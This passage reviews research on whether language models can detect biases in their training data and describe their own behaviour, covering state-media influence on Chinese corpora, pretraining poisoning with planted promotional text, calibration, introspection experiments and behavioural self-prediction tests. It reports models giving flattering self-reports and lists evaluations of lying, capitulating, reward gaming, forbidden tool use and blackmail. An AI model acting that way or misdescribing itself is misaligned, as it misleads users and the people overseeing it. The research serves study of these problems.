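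In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus with almost 190 million Chinese documents. They compared the corpus with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web first.

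Waight and colleagues point out that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it compares copied wording found anywhere with pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the factor was 12, which is still large.

Companies don't publish the training text of commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. Waight and colleagues picked the thousand 20-word phrases most distinctive of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted near-copies of the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but not that they influenced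 the models' views, because a model could have learned an official slogan from articles that quoted it to criticise it.

The third study is the experiment. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
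- ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated documents

Every version then got the same fine-tuning on English instructions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also moved the model in that direction, but less. When Waight and colleagues asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

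These versions of Llama 2 differ only in the added documents, so the documents must have caused the difference in their answers. The correlations can't establish cause in this way, because OLMo 3 and Pythia differ in size, design and much else besides their text. The matched news articles help rule out language and subject matter as the whole explanation. That leaves the slant of the scripts, or possibly their repetitive phrasing, which makes them easier to learn.

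The experiment doesn't measure how much of a commercial model's leaning comes from such text. The scripted articles came last in training before fine-tuning, and later text usually has more influence than earlier text. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset them. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the training order and describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. They repeated it with Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the companies can repeat it on a full commercial training run.

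The effect was strongest when questions were asked in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which both share some written tokens with Chinese. English answers shifted too. This suggested testing commercial models for the same influence by comparing their answers in Chinese and English. If their Chinese training text contains state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

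In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers after translation into a single language, so they couldn't tell which answer was originally Chinese. They judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model was the judge, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. It was 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that the main audit also replicated on models from 2026.

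A difference between languages could have other causes, since people writing in Chinese might think better of China for reasons unrelated to scripts. The sixth study partly addresses this by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English, which didn't happen in countries with a free press. The pattern also didn't appear when the questions in those languages were about the United States or China, which counts against the idea that models are simply more positive in some languages. The comparison is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing in their languages is online. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive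 alone, but argue that state influence on the training text best explains all of them together. That seems right for the direction of the effect, but its size in any commercial model remains unknown.

Chatbots that search the web can pick up a slant from the pages they retrieve rather than from their training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which of a country's news outlets AI systems cite. State-controlled media received 16.7% of those citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English. An auditor who wants to infer something about the training corpus from a chatbot's answers therefore has to turn search off first.

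### What post-training does to a leaning

Besides rewarding preferred answers, preference training usually penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier self. In the ideal case, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_old is the probability of answer y to request x before this training, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards.

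In a hypothetical model, pretraining has made answers in favour of nuclear power four times as probable as answers against it. If the rewards amplify this leaning by multiplying the odds by four, the ratio becomes 16 to 1, and about 94% of the answers are in favour. If the rewards divide the odds by four, the two answers become equally probable and an outsider measures no leaning. On questions where the rewards don't distinguish between the answers, the original odds remain. Actual training only approximates the formula, but a model could well appear balanced on the kinds of question its developers thought of and still favour one side on others.

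In OLMo 3, post-training seems to have amplified leanings the base model already had, though this is only one family of models. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model leaned in the same directions as the finished one. The fine-tuning examples took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did so on three. For the Supreme Court cases, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models and their post-training data. A leaning can also emerge from text with almost no politics in it, as it did in Fulay and colleagues' reward models, where counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents would not have revealed it.

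Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found a case of the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They mainly conclude that propaganda posted by outsiders on public websites can end up in training corpora. To measure the effect, they pretrained small models on web text with a very small amount of added text that praised one company over a rival. Like the Llama 2 experiment, this changed the text deliberately, but during pretraining. The models came to favour the promoted company. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples without the slanted material, and most of the effect disappeared. The larger models kept a smaller share of it than the smallest did, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

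The experiment doesn't settle whether fine-tuning erased the preference or only stopped it from showing. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned models assigned to sentences favouring each company, in a chat format. A model that had lost the preference would get the same score as one that still had it but expressed it only outside that format. If the preference is gone, the model has nothing left to detect. But if it is merely hidden, the weights still contain a trace of the corpus, and a model able to use that trace could report a skew that tests of its answers would miss.

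## What a model could work out about its own training data

Even if the weights retain some information about the corpus, the model still has to use it to work out how the corpus is skewed. Skew is a difference between the corpus and something outside it, and pretraining gives the model only the corpus.

The same texts can make up a skewed or an unskewed corpus, depending on how they were collected. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts on a disputed question, 700 for a view and 300 against it, and we measure skew relative to everything ever published on the question. If the people who built the corpus collected texts from both sides at the same rate, then 70% of everything published is in favour and there is no skew. If they were twice as likely to collect a favourable text, then the published texts are split 350 to 300, which is 54% in favour, and the corpus has a skew of 16 points.

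In general, if p is the share in the corpus, and a favourable text was w times as likely as an unfavourable one to end up there, the share among all published texts is

$$r = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}.$$

If p is 70%, a w of 7/3 gives an even split and a w of 1/2 gives 82%. Every share between 0 and 100% corresponds to some value of w. Collecting a million more texts in the same way would let the model estimate p more precisely but would leave w unknown. A cleverer model couldn't work out w either, because the texts are equally consistent with every value of it.

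The problem is smaller for other reference points. If bias means distance from an even split, r is 50% by definition, and a model that represents p has enough information to calculate the bias. If bias means distance from public opinion, r is a survey result, which might be in the corpus.

### Why good calibration doesn't help

It is tempting to think that a model with a good sense of its own uncertainty would notice a skew. Calibration is the usual measure of that sense. Take n answers, let c_i be the model's stated confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

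$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Zero is the best possible result on both, but a model can have a calibration error of zero and still know very little. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

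Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that each text on the disputed question is in favour. This will be right for new texts from the same collection, so the model's calibration error is zero whether w is 1 or 2. The prediction could be 16 points too high for a fair sample of everything published, but the model never trains on such a sample. Training even works against correcting the prediction to 54%, since that would worsen the Brier score on the training texts from 0.210 to 0.236. Pretraining uses a logarithmic penalty instead, which also favours the 70% prediction. A model could still represent the 54% somewhere while predicting 70%, but this part of training doesn't reward it for doing so.

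Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration is always relative to a particular distribution of questions and answers. They also offer an explanation of why pretraining produces it. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answers but is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would lower its training loss, and pretraining should find such a simple correction. But to apply the correction, the model needs some information, before it starts writing, about how likely it is to give each answer.

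Nakkiran and colleagues tested models' calibration on trivia and mathematics by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including very small ones. In one family of models, they also trained LoRA adapters to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers the adapters predicted best were also the best calibrated. This is some evidence that a model could detect biases in its training data, since it suggests that base models hold usable information about the proportions in their own output, which reflect the proportions in their training text.

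Post-training often damages this calibration. Many of the assistants that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. In one series of models built on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers did little harm to calibration, but preference training did a lot.

Users mostly see the confidence that a model states in words, and its quality varies widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Kadavath and others (2022) with early evidence that models can state calibrated confidence if the prompt is right. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Doing worse than that doesn't by itself show miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated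 model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.21. But no perfectly calibrated model can expect a score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was clearly miscalibrated.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average estimate was 34.2%, while the true chance, based on life tables, was 9.6%. Questions about a model's own training data are presumably hard, so a model's confidence in its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

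The confidence a model states can also differ from what it represents internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the internal activity encoding it is almost unrelated to the activity behind their stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes calibration training after which most of a model's errors were low-confidence ones, and concludes that this training draws on a signal that was already there. Models can act on such a signal to some extent. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* found this by letting models pass questions to a teammate, although surface cues such as question length may explain part of the result. None of these models had been trained to mislead anyone, so a gap between B and R is not by itself a sign of such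 training.

### Reading about training data

A model could learn about w from its corpus if the corpus includes texts about how people collect text, such as papers on datasets, studies of media bias and articles about earlier models. If one of them reported that a web archive stored favourable pages at twice the rate of unfavourable ones, a model could combine this with p and arrive at 54%.

Researchers usually analyse a corpus after a model has been trained on it, which is too late for that model to learn from the analysis. This was the case for the count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in OLMo 3's corpus. Later models can learn from the count, but they have to assume that their own corpus is similar. That assumption is often reasonable, because the four pretraining collections in the study closely resembled one another in their stances. But a model that relies on it isn't detecting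 the skew in its own corpus, since it would give the same description if its developer had quietly removed the skew. A developer could fix this by including a description of the corpus in the post-training examples, and the model's report would then be as reliable as that description.

Such texts may also be rare. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases such as "the chatbot said" in two pretraining corpora. She found 138 in the Pile, which dates from before chatbots were common, and 1,415 in Dolma v1.7, which is about seven times as large. These counts are a rough guide to how much a corpus contains about AI, and a worse one to how much it contains about datasets. There seems to be no published test of whether a model applies what it has read about other corpora to its own.

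### Counting unprompted output

What a model writes without a prompt is a second source of information about its training data. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used this output to investigate what 92 open base models had trained on, since many of the developers had not published full details. They gave each model only the marker that begins a document and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from it. One text from Codegen-16B was Python code for a small web service, and one from Pythia-410M was a patent for removing solid waste from a power station. GPT-4o mini then sorted the texts by type, and it agreed with a human on 85.8% of a test set of 258 documents.

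Liu and colleagues checked the method on models trained on three open corpora by comparing the make-up of the output with that of the corpus.

| Feature | Correlation between output and corpus |
|---|---|
| Web text | 0.916 |
| Reference works | 0.832 |
| Academic text | 0.824 |
| Code | 0.679 |
| Books | 0.374 |
| Frequency of conjunctions | 0.690 |
| Frequency of question words | 0.554 |
| Frequency of numbers | 0.449 |
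| Length of text | 0.214 |

The correlation for web text is weaker evidence than it looks. The p-values imply that it was calculated from about 28 models, but there were three corpora, so the method had only about three true values to match. If one corpus consists almost entirely of web pages and its models write almost nothing else, the correlation will be high even if the method is bad at separating more similar corpora. Correlation also doesn't measure systematic error, so the output could understate every share by half and still correlate perfectly. Mansour and Heckel's experiment, in which random output revealed the proportions of a known mixture, is better evidence that a model's output reflects the actual shares in its training data.

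Neither study measured viewpoints, and counting them would take far more output. About 6% of the English documents in the Dolma 3 sample took a political side. If a model's free output matched that share, 10,000 texts would include about 600 political ones, enough to estimate the left-leaning share of those to within about four percentage points. Estimating the split on a single issue is much harder. If one text in 10,000 argues about nuclear power, the same output would contain about one such text. Prompting the model with "Nuclear power is" would produce plenty, but the wording of the prompt affects which side the texts take.

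In these studies, the researchers counted the outputs with a classifier. A model that could run copies of itself and tally the results could do the same, but it would have no special insight, because anyone else with access could do it too. In an ordinary conversation, the model cannot see its other outputs. The method also gives only a value for p, so a model that counted its output perfectly would still have to choose between 70% and 54%.

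### Remembering how much there was

A model might not need to sample anything if training had left it with a sense of how much text it had seen on each side. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested for something like this with invented diaries. Each diarist had one to eight entries, each a separate training document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and a few details about the day. The researchers fine-tuned small models on the diaries of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists, then asked the models to recall all of one diarist's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none.

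To answer correctly, a model has to recall every entry and then stop. Each number of entries from one to eight was equally common, so a model that remembered every entry but guessed how many there were would be right 12.5% of the time. With 32,000 diarists, the smallest Flan-T5 model scored 13.12%, while OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, scored 91.94%. Smaller models typically recalled a random number of entries and larger ones recalled the right number, although Flan-T5 also needed more diarists to do so. Errors were no more likely when there were more entries to recall.

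Prato and colleagues also trained models on a version of the data in which each person's entries formed a single document. These models performed much better, and every Flan-T5 model was almost perfect. So the difficulty was combining information from separate documents, which a model would also have to do to represent what share of its corpus has a given feature.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about a topic, but a simpler explanation is that the entries were numbered. A model can learn that Tom's last entry is number five like any other fact about him, without any sense of how often he came up. When the researchers supplied the second entry and left out the first, the models continued with the third and fourth, as they would if they were following the numbers. Articles about nuclear power aren't numbered this way, so a model couldn't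 use the same method to work out how many it was trained on.

The models had also practised the task, since training included the recall questions and answers for 90% of the diarists. Training repeated the same few entries many times, whereas pretraining may include thousands of texts on a topic, many of them only once. Prato and colleagues say that recall of topics from pretraining needs further research, and that they lacked the computing power to add the diaries to a large model's pretraining text. A closer test of detection would train copies of a model on unnumbered articles for and against an invented policy, vary the proportion between copies, and ask each copy for its proportion. If the answers followed the proportions without practice on that question, the models would be able to make usable estimates of how much of their training text took each side.

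### Where the sentences come from

A fluent answer about bias or training data is not evidence that a model has done any of this. Šekrst's main aim was to find out where models' statements about themselves originate, particularly statements about consciousness. She followed Pythia and OLMo 2 through 66 stages of pretraining, followed OLMo 2 through its post-training as well, and counted stock phrases in the text used at each stage. Her counts per billion tokens, rounded here, include some phrases that matter for this question:

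| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Fine-tuning examples | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |

People write "I don't have time" far more often than chatbots do. The other phrases are typical of assistants, including "I don't have personal opinions", which a user might read after asking about political bias. That sentence was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the examples that developers chose for post-training. A model that learned it in post-training would presumably produce it whichever way its pretraining text leaned politically.

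The models' behaviour followed the same pattern. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the OLMo 2 base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 as the next word to follow "As an AI language model, I don't have". Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of examples raised this to 0.2461. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt asked it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Removing the hidden markers that signal an assistant's turn to speak cut the share of texts in which the model referred to itself as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%.

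Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of an internal state only if the state helps to produce the report, so that a different state would have produced a different report. She also requires the report to stay the same when only the framing changes. The reports she studied failed these tests. But her models were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, and Dolma v1.7 only approximates the text that OLMo 2 trained on. Learned wording also doesn't make a report false, because people, as she acknowledges, learn from others how to talk about their feelings too.

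Reports about training data should be easier to test than reports about consciousness, because a researcher can change the corpus and see whether the model's answer changes. Nobody can measure whether a model is conscious to check its answer. If a model gives the answer "my training text leaned left" whether it was trained on left-leaning or right-leaning text, something other than the lean of the text is producing that answer.

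### Which skews are detectable

Whether a model could in principle detect a skew depends on what it would need besides a good estimate of p. In this table, "yes" means that the information could be available to the model, not that any model has used it.

| The corpus compared with | What the model needs besides p | Detectable in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| An even split | Nothing | Yes |
| Public opinion | A survey result | Yes, if the corpus contains one |
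| Expert consensus | A reliable account of it | Yes, if the corpus contains one |
| Everything published | The rates of collection | Only if a text documents them |
| Views that left no trace in the corpus | Information from outside | No |

The balance between languages should be among the easiest properties of the training data for a model to estimate, since nearly every document provides evidence of it. A bias on a narrow topic is harder to estimate, because few texts address the topic and the model must also classify each one as for or against a position.

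Missing material is the hardest to detect. A developer might filter out every text that makes a certain argument. If the remaining texts quote the argument or reply to it, a model could infer that somebody had made it and that the originals were missing. If none of them mention it, the corpus is the same as it would be if nobody had ever made the argument.

A corpus that describes how it was collected may still mislead the model, because those descriptions were selected by the same process as everything else. If the collectors gathered twice as many articles in favour of nuclear power, they may also have gathered more articles complaining that the media are unfair to it. A model that relied on those complaints could conclude that its corpus leaned against nuclear power. A survey with a published method is safer, because its result doesn't depend on how many articles repeat it.

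## Whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour

Researchers can check a model's description of its behaviour more easily than its description of its training text, because they can measure the behaviour. Experiments on self-knowledge therefore mostly compare the self-report (R) with the measured leaning (D) and leave out the corpus. They are still relevant to training data, because a skew in the corpus is easiest to see in the model's behaviour. A model that can't describe how it treats job applicants probably can't say much about the text that led it to treat them that way, unless it has read about that text.

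A model that correctly says it leans slightly left might only be describing AI assistants in general, so a match between its report and its behaviour isn't enough to show that it has detected its own bias.

Researchers get round this by comparing the model with an outsider. Let r_AB be the correlation between what model A says about itself and how model B behaves. A has self-knowledge in a useful sense only if

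$$r_{AA} > r_{AB} \quad \text{and} \quad r_{AA} > r_{BA}$$

for other models B. The first condition fails if A's self-description fits every model equally well. The second fails if other models' self-descriptions fit A as well as its own does. A third comparison asks A about AI systems in general and checks whether that answer predicts A's behaviour just as well. If it does, there is no point in asking A about itself.

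### The case for self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. In a typical question, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the real prompt to check the answer.

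Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. Without special training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether a model can predict itself better than another model can, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

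The suggested explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then reports a property of that answer. The ability failed when the answer was long, such as a story, and it didn't carry over to related tasks that required self-awareness.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without any fine-tuning. They asked models to predict things such as the fourth word of their next reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than the answers it gave without reasoning were.

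Naphade and colleagues take the result on dilemmas as proof that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But asking for the choice a model would make after careful thought may simply produce a more careful answer. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this reading. The prediction prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis.

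In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the models' activations on text in capital letters, subtracted the activations on a control text, and treated the difference as the model's representation of "all caps". He then added this difference to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

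At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. The models often reported the detection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey warns that the rest of such an answer may be invented, including remarks that the thought felt "overly intense".

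The experiment meets Šekrst's condition, which Lindsey calls grounding, that the internal state must help to produce the report. But a model that can notice an injected concept, which is a single strong pattern present at one moment, could still miss a political lean learned from millions of documents. Such a lean is spread across the weights and may show only as a slight shift in many separate answers.

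### Simpler explanations

A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model does because the two were trained differently, even if neither has any special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compares nearly identical models, such as copies of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting points.

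They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one of the sentences ungrammatical. For each pair they measured the model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

Song and colleagues asked a model which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If models introspect, a model's answers should track its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a second experiment on predicting words.

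Their test might have missed introspection, though. Suppose a model reports its preferences perfectly, and a near-copy's preferences correlate with its own at 0.95. The model's answers will then correlate at 1 with its own preferences and at 0.95 with the copy's. The similarity between the two models already predicts this difference, so the test would find no evidence of self-access. The weak agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence against introspection. Most models judged grammar accurately by either method, but the agreement between methods had a kappa of only about 0.25.

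*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the models in Lindsey's experiment may only have noticed that something was odd. Singh and colleagues used open models, because outsiders can't inject anything into Claude. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", they detected some of the real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had been manipulated. When a third option for a manipulated prompt was added, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

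The result for Claude is therefore still unsettled. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, which suggests that they keep text and injected patterns separate to some degree. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-option test on those models.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Ji-An and others, in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier predicted the labels about as well using only the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them. The models could therefore have succeeded without introspection, by working out the labels from the text.

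In a further control, Singh and colleagues built labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. This is weaker evidence, because even a model with full access to its activations would struggle to find one arbitrary direction among thousands from the examples in a prompt.

Some argue that real introspection needs not only privileged access but also a second process that takes the model's own processing as its input, and that only evidence about the model's internal mechanisms could establish this. An auditor of bias doesn't need this standard, though a philosopher of mind may want it, because a report that tracked the model's bias would be useful however the model produced it. It is more important for an auditor to check whether someone else with the same text could have given the same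 answer.

### Nine behaviours, with controls

Blandfort and Pawar applied such checks to behaviour across many situations, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model is biased. Their nine evaluations measure:

- demographic bias in decisions about people
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- picking an answer the model thinks is wrong because it earns more points
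- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy as a customer service agent
- passing the customer to a human
- blackmail and other harmful acts in staged scenarios
- accuracy in different school and university subjects

The researchers tested twelve entries: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three with and without reasoning. Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In the evaluation of giving up correct answers, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measure how often the model gives up a correct answer in each subject. The model then predicts those rates. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and a model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores zero.

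| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|
| A description, asked about itself | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| A description, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Its own past results, read by the model itself | +0.19 | −0.16 |
| The same results, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.28 | −0.04 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.26 |
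| The exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.29 |
| How other models actually behaved | +0.53 | +0.31 |

Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation between their descriptions of themselves and their behaviour from +0.04 to +0.24, still less than a third of the maximum possible given measurement noise. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave a correlation of +0.28, a difference within the margin of error. Averaging what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than either method.

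When a model saw the exact items, its answers correlated almost equally with its own behaviour (r_AA = +0.27) and with that of other models (r_AB = +0.25). In a separate check on the smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar asked each one to predict how accurate every model, identified by name, would be in different subjects. All five of the other models predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

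When models could see the exact questions, their predictions of accuracy best matched their own results, even when they were asked about another named model. This made them seem better at predicting their own accuracy than other models', but it was not a sign of self-knowledge. Reading a question apparently starts the process of answering it, which affects the prediction whichever model it is supposed to be about.

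Blandfort and Pawar detected no advantage for larger models. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the leading models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. They had planned to claim that there was no meaningful gain, but they say the interval was too wide to support this. A modest improvement with scale therefore remains possible.

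These results can be reconciled with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting its answer to a single prompt, but only from +0.18 to +0.19 at predicting its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a report to the answer to one prompt because that answer is present in the computation that produces it, whereas a tendency across many situations isn't present in any single computation. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

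If they are right, some questions about training data should be much easier for a model than others. A model can produce the probabilities for the next word after "Nuclear power is" in one computation, and these partly reflect how often different continuations appeared in the training text. To say whether the text leaned left across hundreds of subjects, it would have to combine many such results or repeat something it had read.

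### Demographic bias

Demographic bias is the closest of the nine behaviours to what a user would ask about. The evaluation asks the model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, a job or parole, and varies the applicant's age, sex and race. It measures the gap in favourable decisions between each group and 40-year-old white men.

A poor self-report would mean little if all models were biased in the same way, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is with

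$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where r_pool is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result is the share of reliable variation that other models' behaviour doesn't explain. It was about 0.04 for accuracy by subject, because models find the same subjects hard. For demographic bias it was 0.76. This is an upper limit, since some of that variation may be nothing a model could ever report, but it leaves plenty of room for self-knowledge.

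The self-reports didn't use it. Their average correlation with measured bias was −0.11. Measurements for five of the twelve entries were too noisy to score, which leaves seven, each with 33 conditions. With numbers that small, this result could easily arise by chance from a true value of zero, so the minus sign probably doesn't mean that the models report the opposite of their actual biases.

The figure also depends on which decisions the researchers ask about. In the data they used to develop their methods, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at +0.35 with their own measured bias, but at +0.74 with one another. The models were apparently giving a shared account of which groups AI systems favour. That account matched their measured bias on some kinds of decision, but did not on the kinds held back for the final test.

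When the models saw the exact cases, the correlation rose to +0.26, the same as for the question about AI agents in general. There was one faint sign of self-knowledge: the models' predictions carried a little information beyond what other models' behaviour provided (partial correlation +0.15, interval +0.05 to +0.26). However, this could also come from careful reading of cases that the other models happened to treat differently.

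### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general mainly makes its answer more flattering. On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower on average than those of AI agents in general. When models could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. They rated their own accuracy 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons, though the intervals for the harmful behaviours exclude zero by a wide margin.

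Models are less likely to predict that they will do something when the prompt describes it in more damning terms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would pick the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the prompt included a statement that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction dropped to zero.

Some of this may come from a misunderstanding about the question. A model asked what it would do tends to state a policy ("I would not"), while a model asked what AI agents do estimates a frequency. In one check, 72% of answers to the first question were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers to the second. Similarly, a model that says "I treat all applicants equally" could be stating an intention that a user takes for a measurement.

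The shift didn't appear for demographic bias. The two questions differed by 3 points for descriptions and 0 points for exact cases. But the measure would probably have missed a flattering answer, because the gap between two groups can be positive or negative and the flattering answer is that there is no gap. If a model reports zero when the true gaps are +10 and −10, its errors average to zero. So the result rules out a general shift towards one group, but it doesn't show that models accurately report how biased they are.

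Someone asking a model about its biases can easily also ask, "Which groups do AI systems favour in decisions like this?" This general question should bring out the same knowledge with less self-flattery. It won't reveal what is unusual about the model, but on this evidence the direct question won't either.

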